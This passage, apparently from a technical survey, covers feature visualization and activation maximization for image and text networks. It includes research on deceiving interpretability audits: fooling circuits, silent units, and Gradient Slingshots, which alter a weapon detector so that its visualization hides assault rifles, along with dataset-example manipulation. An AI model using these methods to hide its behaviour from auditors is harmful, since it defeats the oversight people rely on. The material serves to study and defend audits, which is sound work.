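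For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These still activate the unit more than nearly all other images in ImageNet. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and fell almost to chance when they had optimized images. The optimized images evidently helped people mainly with the most extreme photographs.

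All three studies used the 2017 method, which may account for some of the shortfall, since Fel and colleagues' MACO images did help people in a similar task.

### A circuit that produces false images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether someone could change a unit's optimized image without changing how the unit responds to photographs. If so, the image alone is not reliable evidence of how the unit responds to them.

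They wanted to build a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimized image shows a donut. They took two output units of GoogLeNet, one that responds to feathers (F) and one that responds to donuts (D). Their *fooling circuit* has six units. Each letter below stands for a unit's activation, and k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F.

- F is the existing feather unit.
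- D is the existing donut unit.
- E is an added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the optimization process.
- B = max(0, D − kE). It passes on the donut unit's activation when E is 0, and is zero when E is 1.
- C = max(0, F + kE − k). It passes on the feather unit's activation when E is 1, and is zero when E is 0.
- A = B + C. This is the deceptive unit.

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. Since E is 1, B is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A is 8, the same as the feather unit. Now suppose an image partway through optimization gives the same F and D. Since E is 0, B is 1 and C is max(0, 8 − 100) = 0, so A is 1, the same as the donut unit. Small changes to the image leave C at zero, so no gradient passes through C. The search therefore follows only the gradient of the donut unit and produces an image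 of a donut.

The circuit depends on the classifier telling optimized images from photographs, which turns out to be easy. Optimization starts from noise and ends with a synthetic image, and none of the images along the way look much like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from various stages of optimization. It classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly, even though the optimized ones came from units not used to make the training images. Turning off the random shifts and rotations during optimization made the images look quite different, but the classifier recognized them just as accurately.

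The researchers then added a copy of the circuit for every output unit, so that each unit produced the optimized image of the unit 100 places away. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which its first choice of class is correct, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the classifier mistook some photographs for optimized images. The false image can also come from outside the network. The researchers made a unit's optimized image resemble the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter whose weights were copied from the painting.

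The circuit is poorly hidden. The original feather and donut units still produce their own optimized images, and anyone who inspects the architecture can find the extra parts.

### Silent units

Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to do without the classifier, based on the fact that optimized images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they kept each original activation y but added a second term:

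ȳ = y + max(0, g(x) + b)

Here g(x) is the output of an added filter, which combines the unit's original filter with a strong component at right angles to it. The constant b is negative enough that the second term is zero for photographs, so they call the added unit *silent*. For example, if g(x) never exceeds 10 on photographs, b = −10 keeps the term at zero. But if an optimized image raises g(x) to 40, the term contributes 30. Once the search raises g(x) above −b, the added filter influences the gradient and can steer the image towards whatever its designer chose.

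This method made the optimized images for all 512 units in the layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet. The network's predictions also stayed the same on all 5,878 photographs in a collection with none of the ImageNet classes.

Optimized images also produce much higher activations than natural images in quite different models. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a model that predicts brain activity, including the response of an area that specializes in faces. An optimized image raised this predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

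The gap is smaller in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, and some photographs activate a unit more than its optimized image does. Geirhos and colleagues therefore had to lower the threshold for such a network, which meant that some photographs activated the added units. The network's accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%. They acknowledge that stopping the search at a moderate activation might avoid the added units altogether, but they expect an attacker who knew of this defence could get around it.

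### Layer-by-layer comparison in an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues agree that deliberate tampering of this kind may rarely be plausible. But the fooling circuit works because photographs and optimized images take different paths through it, which could also happen in a network that nobody has tampered with. They therefore tested an ordinary GoogLeNet.

The test used output units, since each has a known class that it should respond to. The researchers picked ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each. They ran these images and ordinary photographs through the network, and compared the resulting activations two images at a time in each layer. As a measure of similarity they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if the units that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other. They then rescaled the results:

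score = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

where r_opt is the average correlation between an optimized image and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. With a score of 1, an optimized image of a cat would be as similar to cat photographs as they are to one another. With a score of 0, it would be no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza is.

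The scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Low scores in the earliest layers would not matter much, because an optimized image may reasonably have different colours and edges from a photograph. But the researchers argue that scores should be high in the middle and later layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to complex concepts and parts of objects.

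A reviewer asked whether the scores were low simply because optimized images are so unlike the network's training data. The researchers recalculated r_same and r_diff on two other collections of photographs, including the one with no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than an optimized image was to an ImageNet photograph. This shows that unfamiliar photographs take similar paths to one another, but not whether they take similar paths to familiar photographs of the same thing, which would answer the reviewer more directly.

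Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad conclusion to draw from ten classes in one network. Their test also penalizes optimized images for some differences that should count in their favour. If an image shows a bird without the usual branch, it will not activate the units that respond to branches, so its activations will be less similar to those of a typical bird photograph. The researchers mention the reverse problem, in which a unit detects grass but its optimized image shows cows on grass. Such an image could pass the test and still be misleading. A missing branch or other background still seems unlikely to account for scores near 0 in so many layers, because the bird itself should make the activations more similar.

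### What the strongest input reveals about a function

A better optimization method might pass this test. Geirhos and colleagues also considered whether any version of activation maximization could come with a guarantee. They assumed that the activation and every number in the input lie between 0 and 1, and that a perfect search finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and returns both activations. They then asked how well someone with this information can predict f(x), the activation for a new input x.

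There is always one safe prediction, the midpoint between the lowest activation f_min and the highest activation f_max. It can never be wrong by more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Their main theorem is that no rule for predicting a function's values from its highest and lowest points can guarantee an error smaller than half the function's range. For any function and any such rule, there is another function with the same highest and lowest points for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds even if the function is known to belong to a trained neural network or to be made up of linear pieces.

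For example, suppose a unit has a single input x, and its activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The activation might stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise steadily to 1, or it might rise steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. Both functions fit the search results, but at x = 0.5 the activation is 0 for one and 1 for the other, so any prediction at that point will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

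The researchers proved similar results for the easier task of deciding only whether f(x) is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. The table shows what a perfect search can guarantee, given what is already known about the unit.

| What one knows about the unit | Can one predict its activation, even roughly? | Can one tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
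| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| Its activation is made up of linear pieces | No | No |
| Its activation only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| Its activation is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low enough |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
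| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

In the negative result for linear units, the only restriction is that each input stays between 0 and 1. The strongest input then has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so it reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. If the norm of the image were fixed instead, the best image would be proportional to the weights. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the type of constraint can therefore affect how much the result reveals.

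A "no" in the table means that the prediction isn't guaranteed to be right, though it may still be right for a particular unit. The theorem is therefore consistent with the studies in which people did better than chance. People may often correctly interpret the units that ordinary training produces, but the researchers know of no way to tell in advance which units those are. How often training produces misleading units is an open question. The argument also applies to the dataset examples that activate a unit most strongly, since two functions can agree on those and differ elsewhere, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimized images.

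The theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, and there is weak evidence for this. Geirhos and colleagues tested it on 84 GoogLeNet units for which they had results from human participants. They started a search from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction in the first few steps. Participants tended to do better on units whose gradient changed direction less (a rank correlation of −0.36). But their performance was not correlated with the straightness of the whole path, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

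They still recommend feature visualization for exploration, but not for confirmation. An optimized image can suggest a hypothesis about what a unit detects, but that hypothesis then needs testing by other means. They advise always using the images together with other methods, including dataset examples. They also warn against relying on optimized images in an audit by someone who did not train the network, such as a regulator.

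### Deceptive images without an added circuit

An auditor who knows about fooling circuits can check the architecture for extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that an attacker can manipulate visualizations without changing the architecture, by training the existing weights a little further.

It exploits the fact that the search nearly always starts in the same region, from random noise with known statistics. Let q be the list of numbers that the search adjusts, such as the Fourier coefficients of the image, and let q* be the list for a picture of the attacker's choice. The attacker picks out a "tunnel" that leads from the starting region to q*, and trains the unit so that everywhere in the tunnel its gradient is

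∇f(q) = γ(q* − q)

where γ is a positive constant. This gradient always points straight at the chosen picture. A step of size η changes q to q + ηγ(q* − q), which multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηγ. If ηγ is 0.1, for example, only about 0.5% of the original distance is left after 50 steps. Another term in the training objective penalizes any change in the layer's activations on real photographs. Photographs lie outside the tunnel, so the unit can go on responding to them much as before.

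The proof that the search ends at the chosen picture covers only plain gradient ascent. The attack still worked against the 2017 method, which uses random transformations, but was less precise. Bareeva and colleagues tested this on the output unit for wolf spiders in a ResNet-50, with a picture of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. The new optimized images had the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball, but not the target's composition. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit was still as good at distinguishing wolf spiders from other images. Giving more weight to the manipulation made the images only slightly more similar to the target and reduced accuracy to 71.52%.

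They also built a case in which the deception could do harm. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP, a widely used image model, but labelled every assault rifle in the training data as a non-weapon. In the original model, the optimized image for the direction that represents assault rifles clearly showed one, so an auditor who traced "non-weapon" decisions back to this direction could discover the problem. After the attack, the optimized image showed a penguin. The detector still classified all assault rifles as non-weapons, and it recognized 98.04% of other weapons, compared with 99.30% before.

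A dataset search exposes this deception. None of the 100 photographs that most activated the assault rifle direction showed a penguin, and most of them were the same as before the attack. For the wolf spider unit, the top photograph showed a Dalmatian, but none of the other 99 did.

Attackers can also manipulate dataset examples. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes how to train a network further so that a unit's top photographs change while the network's predictions stay nearly the same. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed the top photographs and the optimized images together. They chose two photographs and trained all the channels in a layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, to respond strongly to anything very similar to either one. Most channels in the layer ended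 up with the same top photographs and the same optimized images, so neither method could be used to tell them apart.

Bareeva and colleagues object that this attack preserves only the network's performance, not its internal activations, so it may change what the units do. It does to some extent, since the channels respond to the chosen photographs afterwards. But Nanfack and colleagues found that, in one layer, the ranking of photographs by how strongly they activated a channel stayed fairly similar overall, and concluded that the channel's behaviour had changed only slightly. Photographs from across the whole range of activations would presumably have represented these channels more accurately than the top few did.

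## Optimized phrases for a small recurrent network, 2018

Activation maximization on images relies on changing pixels slightly, but text has no equivalent of a slightly changed pixel. In 2018, three researchers in Munich tried four ways around this problem on a small network trained on image captions. Only one found phrases with higher activations than any phrase in the captions.

### Why the image method does not carry over to text

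A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which are only labels. If "horse" is token 5,000 and "teapot" is token 5,001, there is no token 5,000.3, and the two words are unrelated. As Denamganaï and Subr (2026) explain in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, the embedding lookup therefore has no derivative with respect to the token number. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on continuous numbers, so a gradient can pass from the unit back to the embeddings but not to the token numbers.

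That gradient shows how to change an embedding, but very few vectors correspond to a token. A model with 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 valid points in its embedding space, which might have 1,024 dimensions, so a small step from one point almost never ends on another.

A researcher also can't try every text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹², or about 10⁵⁶, texts of 12 tokens. Testing a billion of them per second would take nearly 10⁴⁰ years. Each additional token multiplies the number of texts by 50,000. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) note in *GPT, But Backwards* that the vocabularies of modern models can exceed 100,000 tokens.

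Gradient ascent can work even in a very large search space. If each of CaffeNet's 154,587 input numbers can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 370,000 digits, but gradient ascent still finds strongly activating images in a few thousand steps because the gradient gives a useful direction for every pixel at once. For text, researchers needed a method that would give similar guidance for changing words.

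### Four ways to optimize a phrase

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) compared four candidates in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, a three-page workshop paper. They had two concerns about corpus search, the usual alternative. A unit might appear to depend on grammar only because the corpus contains no ungrammatical sentences. A unit that responds to both food and sports might also appear to respond to only one, because the two rarely occur in the same sentence.

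Each token in the network is a whole word. The network receives a phrase of T words as a list of embeddings E = [e₁, …, e_T], and f(E) is the activation of the chosen unit.

The simplest method treats the embeddings as if they were pixels and applies gradient ascent to them directly:

argmax over E of f(E)

At the end, the researchers replaced each optimized vector with the nearest embedding of a real word. The average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.24, an angle of about 76 degrees, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, if a vocabulary had 10,000 embeddings pointing in random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the best match for a given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.12.

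Replacing an optimized embedding with the nearest word's embedding can lose most of the activation. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, a and b, and a unit's activation is 10 − (a − 2)² − 40(b − 2)². The search finds the peak at (2, 2), where the activation is 10. The vocabulary has one word at (2, 1.5) and another at (4, 2). The first is much closer to the peak, but its activation is 0, whereas the second's is 6. Distance in embedding space is a poor guide to activation because the unit is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

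The second method optimizes a set of weights on words. In matrix form, the embedding lookup is E = XM, where M is the embedding table and the rows of X are the one-hot vectors of the words in the phrase. If the entries of X can be any numbers, the lookup becomes an ordinary multiplication and the gradient can pass through it:

argmax over X of f(XM)

This is a relaxation because it replaces the choice of one word with a continuous blend of all of them. At the end, the researchers form a phrase from the word with the largest weight at each position.

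These weights are unconstrained, so they can become very large or negative. An input might be 30 times "pizza" minus 12 times "dog", which is unlike anything the network received in training. If the vocabulary has enough words, any vector is some weighted sum of word vectors. The second method therefore searches the same space as the first, with the same peaks, and differs only in the direction of its steps, much as the Fourier basis does for images.

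The third method forces the weights at each position to be positive and to add up to one, by passing them through a softmax:

argmax over X of f(PM), where p_t = softmax(x_t)

Here x_t is the row of X for position t, and p_t is the resulting row of P. Every input is now a weighted average of real embeddings. But the best average may spread its weight over many words, and the objective does not reward concentrating it on one. Suppose a vocabulary has two words whose embeddings are the single numbers 0 and 1, and a unit's activation is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The search will give each word a weight of one half, but the activation is zero for whichever word the researcher then picks.

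The fourth method, Gumbel-softmax, pushes the blend towards a single word as the search proceeds. Two groups published the technique independently in November 2016, and both intended it for training networks that make discrete choices internally. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) gave it its usual name in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, while Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) called it *The Concrete Distribution*. Poerner and her coauthors applied it to the weights from the third method:

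q_t = softmax((log p_t + g_t) / τ)

The search then maximizes f(QM), where q_t is the row of Q for position t. The temperature τ is positive, and the experimenter lowers it during the search. The vector g_t contains random noise, with a fresh value −log(−log u) for each word, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

The effect of the temperature is easiest to see without the noise. Dividing log p by τ is the same as raising each weight to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. For three words with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives:

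| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the input is almost exactly the embedding of the first word. The search can no longer use an even blend of words with unequal scores, so it is limited to activations close to those that real words produce.

Without noise, the word with the largest weight when the temperature fell would always win. Suppose the random numbers u for the three words are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, so that the noise values are about 0.37, 2.25 and 0.37. Adding them to the logarithms of the weights gives −0.33, 1.05 and −1.24. The second word now has the highest score, and at a temperature of 0.1 it receives more than 99.99% of the weight. Maddison and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, each word's probability of getting the highest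 score equals its original weight, so here the first word would win 50% of the draws, the second 30% and the third 20%. The search therefore tries different words and shifts weight towards those that raise the activation.

Using a very low temperature from the start would keep every input close to a real phrase, but the gradient would be erratic. A word's final weight q changes with its score at a rate of q(1 − q)/τ. With τ = 0.01, this rate is 25 when a word holds exactly half the weight, and practically zero when one word is clearly ahead. In the limit of zero temperature, only the largest entry is picked, and the derivative is zero almost everywhere because a slight change in the scores does not change which entry is largest. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend starting at a high temperature, where gradients are steadier, and lowering it to a small value above zero. Poerner and her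 coauthors likewise lowered the temperature slowly.

### The experiment on Imaginet

The network was a new implementation of Imaginet, a model that *Learning language through pictures* (Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi, 2015) introduced. Imaginet has two halves that share one table of word embeddings. Each half is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running vector called the hidden state. At each word, learned gates set how much of the hidden state to replace. The language half predicts the next word after each word of a caption. After the last word, the visual half predicts the features that an image classifier computes from the captioned photograph.

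Poerner and her coauthors used embeddings and hidden states of 1,024 numbers each, and trained the model on 566,435 captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with about five captions each. The image features came from data published with *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal* (Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi, 2017). Each photograph's features are the average of those that the classifier VGG-16 computes for ten crops of the photograph.

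Most of the analysis concerns the last layer of each half, the projection layer. In the language half, each unit in this layer is the pre-softmax score for one vocabulary word as the next word. In the visual half, each unit is one predicted image feature and has no name. The researchers picked 160 units at random from each projection layer and looked for a phrase for each unit using all four methods and a corpus search. They compared the activations of the final phrases, which were made of real words, so a method got no credit for a blend that no text could reproduce.

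They also tested the hidden states. A single unit's activation is easy to push to its limit, so they optimized the average activation of groups of units that tended to be active together on phrases from the corpus.

Optimizing embeddings, unconstrained weights or softmax weights produced phrases that could not compete with those from the corpus. Gumbel-softmax beat the corpus in all four tests. The researchers used paired t-tests, which take the difference between the two methods for each unit and divide the average difference by its standard error. They subtracted the Gumbel-softmax result from the corpus result, so negative values favour Gumbel-softmax:

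| Part of Imaginet | t |
|---|---|
| Visual half, projection layer | −23.5 |
| Language half, projection layer | −33.6 |
| Visual half, hidden state | −14.1 |
| Language half, hidden state | −21.7 |

All four results have p < 0.001. With 160 units, a t of −23.5 means the average difference was almost twice its standard deviation, so the advantage was consistent across units and did not depend on a few large gains.

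A perfect search over all phrases would always find one that activates a unit at least as strongly as the best corpus phrase. The result is still informative because the other three methods produced lower activations than the corpus did. It shows that Gumbel-softmax was effective at raising activations in this network, but not that its phrases explain the units better.

### Pizzas, umbrellas and races

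The paper prints five-word phrases for seven units. Each optimized phrase activated its unit 16% to 43% more than the best phrase in the corpus did. Five of the seven are below, with the misspellings from Imaginet's dictionary.

| Unit | Best phrase in the corpus | Activation | Gumbel-softmax phrase | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
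| Visual 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball | 65.00 | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat | 75.30 |
| Language, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| Language, "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |
| Language, "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |

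The optimized phrases for the visual half are lists of related things, with almost no function words such as "a" and "and". The corpus phrases do contain function words, but so does almost any caption. In the language half, some optimized phrases end in a grammatical fragment that leads into the predicted word, such as "under an" before "umbrella" and "to their" before "left". The researchers concluded from this that the visual half responds to content words and not to function words, while the language half has learned some syntax.

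An earlier experiment on ordinary captions supports much of this. In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) removed one word at a time from captions and measured how far the final hidden state moved:

omission score = 1 − cosine(h(S), h(S without word i))

where h(S) is the hidden state at the end of sentence S. In the visual half, removing a noun usually had a large effect and removing a function word a small one. In the language half, the effects were more even, and relatively larger for prepositions and determiners. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), who organized the workshop where the 2018 paper appeared, describe the optimized phrases in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* as confirming this finding.

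The omission scores are better evidence, however, because they directly measure the effect of removing words from real captions. An optimized phrase has only five positions, and the search fills each with whatever word raises the activation most. If "pizza" adds 10 to a unit's activation and "the" adds 1, the best phrase will leave out "the", even though the unit responds to it. A word may therefore be absent because the unit ignores it or because a stronger word displaced it.

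Word lists such as "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" also don't show that the visual half is sensitive to word order. In *Learning language through pictures*, Chrupała and colleagues found that scrambling a caption made it harder to retrieve the right photograph, even with a version of the model trained only on images. For a caption about kitchen utensils hanging from a board, the full model retrieved pictures of utensils, but when the words were scrambled, it treated "kitchen" as the topic. Kádár and colleagues found that the visual half gives more weight to words early in a sentence, where captions usually name their main subject.

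The "race" unit is the paper's example of what corpus search missed. The best phrase in the corpus leads up to "horse race", so a researcher who looked only at that phrase would connect the unit with horses. The optimized phrase contains both horses and motorcycles, and Poerner and her coauthors conclude that the unit responds to both kinds of racing. They had expected corpus search to miss this kind of mixture. Their conclusion is plausible, since a caption about motorcycles could easily continue with "race".

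But this compares only one phrase with one other. Kádár and colleagues had examined the 20 contexts that most activated each unit, and such a list might well have included a motorcycle race. The presence of "motocycles" in the optimized phrase also doesn't prove that the word contributes much. The phrase also contains "enthusiast", which may be there because it helps or because the search never found a better word for that position. Replacing each word in turn and measuring the activation would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such test.

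All these results depend on the researchers' stated assumption that a phrase with a higher activation represents a unit better. They did not test whether the phrases help people predict a unit's response, and for image networks the inputs with the highest activations were not the most helpful. The objective had no term for fluency, so it did not favor phrases that anyone might write. A list of foods reached an activation of 64.46, well above that of any caption, and a researcher has to guess how much of the list matters at ordinary activation levels.

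### The same relaxations on later models

Thompson and colleagues later called the results on Imaginet a moderate success on a smaller model. They contrasted this success with the failure of the same relaxation on BERT and chose to search over real tokens instead.

Relaxations have since done better on transformers in a related task, finding a prompt that makes a model produce a given output. Denamganaï and Subr searched for prompts of 10 or 80 tokens that would make two small language models, with 135 million and 3 billion parameters, produce a chosen 20-token text. Gumbel-softmax with a fixed temperature did little better than REINFORCE, an older method that estimates the gradient by sampling words and scoring them. The search worked well once each position in the prompt had its own temperature, which gradient descent adjusted along with the word weights. With 80-token prompts and 2,048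 steps, it reproduced the target perfectly or nearly so. The comparison does not directly test the 2018 recipe, which lowered the temperature on a schedule, but it shows how much the results can depend on temperature.

Skapars and colleagues went back to the plain softmax, without noise, and tried to recover the exact prompt behind a model's output. Their method shrinks the word weights slightly after every step, periodically restarts parts of the search, and checks at each step whether the highest-weighted tokens already solve the problem. Given the model's full next-token scores, it recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to 10 tokens on a model with 33 million parameters. On a model with 3 billion parameters and a vocabulary three times as large, it recovered 99.6% of two-token prompts, 42.4% of five-token prompts and no ten-token prompts.

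On Imaginet, the softmax relaxation had been one of the methods that did worse than corpus search. The task may explain part of the difference. When the target is the output of a real prompt, that prompt is a perfect solution, and a blend of tokens is unlikely to match every score as well. A search for the highest activation has no such target, and a blend can easily score higher than every real phrase.

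## Attempts on BERT and why they fell short, 2020 to 2023

Poerner and colleagues had outperformed corpus search with Gumbel-softmax on Imaginet. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried the technique on BERT, a much larger network. BERT is a transformer with 12 layers, a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. Each vector depends on the whole sentence, including later words. The technique worked for some neurons and failed for others, and much of the article investigates why.

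### Searches that ended below their starting point

For each neuron, Bäuerle and Wexler first searched a large corpus for the sentences that activated it most. They started the optimization from one of the top ten, expecting that changing words would produce higher activations than any in the corpus. They kept two special tokens fixed, one that starts every BERT input and one that marks the end of a sentence, because the optimization failed completely when it could change those too. They let it change anything from one word to the whole sentence.

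In one successful run, which the article plots step by step, the activation rose 31%, from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. Other runs often ended with a lower activation than they started with. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but still sometimes failed. The article gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were.

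A search that ends with a lower activation than it started with has failed as an optimizer, whatever the neuron detects, because the starting sentence was already a valid and better answer.

To find out where the activation was lost, they measured it at every step for both the blend of tokens the search was using and the sentence made of the highest-weighted token at each position. Early in the search, the blends gave high activations that real tokens did not match. The two values converged only as the temperature fell, and in the failed runs they converged at a low level.

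### How annealing can discard the best token

Bäuerle and Wexler then simplified the problem by letting the search change only one word. With a single position to fill, they could also try every token in the vocabulary there and measure the activation. This takes about 30,000 runs of the model but is certain to find the best token.

In one example, the best token was "hands", but its weight was very low partway through the search and never recovered. By the end, the search could choose only among "pile", "gas" and "gles", which are fragments BERT uses to continue a word, and none of them activated the neuron strongly. Bäuerle and Wexler blame annealing, the gradual lowering of the temperature, because a token that contributes little to the early blends may drop out even if it would activate the neuron strongly by itself.

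A toy case makes this exact. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4), and a unit computes min(e₁, e₂), the smaller of the two numbers in its input. The activation is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C, so C is the best token. Now let the search blend them, with weight c on C and the rest split equally between A and B. The activation is

(1 − c)/2 + 0.4c = 0.5 − 0.1c

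Any weight on C lowers this, so at a high temperature the search removes C and arrives at half A and half B. That blend has an activation of 0.5, more than any single token can reach. As the temperature falls, the search has to settle on A or B, and the activation drops to 0.

It could still go back to C in principle, but the gradient hardly points that way. If the weights p are the softmax of a list of scores s, the activation changes with the score of token k at the rate

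∂f/∂s_k = p_k(g_k − ḡ)

where g_k is the rate at which the activation rises with the weight of token k, and ḡ is the average of these rates, weighted by p. (A temperature τ divides every entry by τ, which leaves their proportions unchanged.) Because of the factor p_k, a token with almost no weight receives almost no gradient, however good it is. *ShortListing Model* (2025), which concerns a method for generating discrete data, uses the same property of the softmax to explain why training can stall when the weights are very small.

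If the weights in the toy case have reached 0.9 for A, 0.099 for B and 0.001 for C, the input is (0.9004, 0.0994). Only the second number affects the activation, so g is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C. The gradient is about 0.089 for B's score and 0.0003 for C's, so the search raises B's score about 300 times as fast as C's and moves back towards the blend of A and B.

A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program often chooses its actions with a softmax over scores. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes this problem as a "gravity well". Gradient ascent moves towards a poor action, then needs many steps to move away from it because the best action has so little weight.

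The random noise in Gumbel-softmax gives discarded tokens an occasional chance, but a token with a weight of 0.001 is drawn only once in a thousand times. Bäuerle and Wexler describe the softmax and the falling temperature but not the noise, so it is unclear how much of a chance "hands" had. Without noise, slower cooling would not keep C in the toy case, because it would only give the search more time to remove it. Other ways of setting the temperature, such as the adjustable ones Denamganaï and Subr later used, might have helped some of the runs on BERT succeed.

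### A token whose neighbours do not activate the neuron

As a second explanation, Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that some neurons are so specialized that a gradient search can hardly find their peaks, since nothing about an input close to the right token indicates that a much better one is nearby. In another example, the token "for" strongly activated the neuron under study. They measured the neuron's activation for the tokens whose embeddings were most similar to that of "for". None activated it nearly as strongly, and none was among its thirty most activating tokens.

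This evidence is less direct than the "hands" example. Gumbel-softmax can shift weight to "for" from any other token, so it does not have to pass through the neighbours of "for". Its success depends on whether adding a little of "for" to the current blend raises the activation. Inactive neighbours suggest that the neuron's response is narrow, but a proper test would have plotted the activation along the line from another token to "for".

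BERT's hidden vectors as a whole change more smoothly than this neuron. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced tokens in 500 examples with close substitutes and measured how far the hidden vectors moved. The two substitutes most similar in meaning moved them least, although the results varied more in deeper layers. A neuron's activation is only one of the vector's 768 numbers, so it can drop sharply while the vector as a whole barely moves.

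A neuron that responds narrowly can still be easy to interpret. If "for" were the only token that activated this neuron, trying every token would reveal that, and the only problem would be with gradient ascent. If the rest of the top thirty were unrelated words, the neuron would also be a poor unit to study, but the article does not discuss what those words were.

### Reconstructing a sentence from a whole layer

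Bäuerle and Wexler also gave the same method a different task. They ran a sentence through BERT and saved all the activations in one layer. Starting from a random sentence of the same length, they then searched for an input that would reproduce those activations. If squared distance is the measure of error, the search minimizes

Σₜ ‖hₜ(x) − hₜ*‖²

where hₜ* is the saved vector at position t and hₜ(x) is the vector that the current input produces there. They repeated this for every layer.

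The search worked comparatively well. It reconstructed earlier layers more completely than later ones and recovered some words correctly from every layer. Bäuerle and Wexler took this as a sign that their approach had no major conceptual flaw. The result does show that gradients can guide a search through BERT to real words, but the target was also much easier.

The toy vocabulary shows why. Suppose the target is C's own embedding, (0.4, 0.4). With weight c on C and the rest split equally between A and B, the squared distance from the target is 0.02(1 − c)², which falls as c increases and reaches zero only at c = 1. The blend of half A and half B, which was the best input for the single unit, is now the worst of these blends. But if the target were only the unit's activation for C, a single number, a blend of 40% A and 60% B would match it exactly.

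For a ten-token sentence, the search has 7,680 numbers to match in each layer of BERT. A blend gains nothing by exceeding them and is unlikely to match them all. The target also has a separate vector for each position, which helps identify which word is wrong. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a linear map from BERT's hidden vectors back to its input embeddings. They then picked the token in the sentence whose embedding was nearest to the map's output, and this was the right token 93% of the time even in the last layer. But they chose only among the tokens of that sentence, 58 on average, which is much easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

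Brunner and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden vector. The token at the vector's own position contributed a median of 31% after the first layer, 14% after the sixth and 11% after the last. In later layers, an error at one position can therefore come from many words, which may be why Bäuerle and Wexler found those layers harder to reconstruct.

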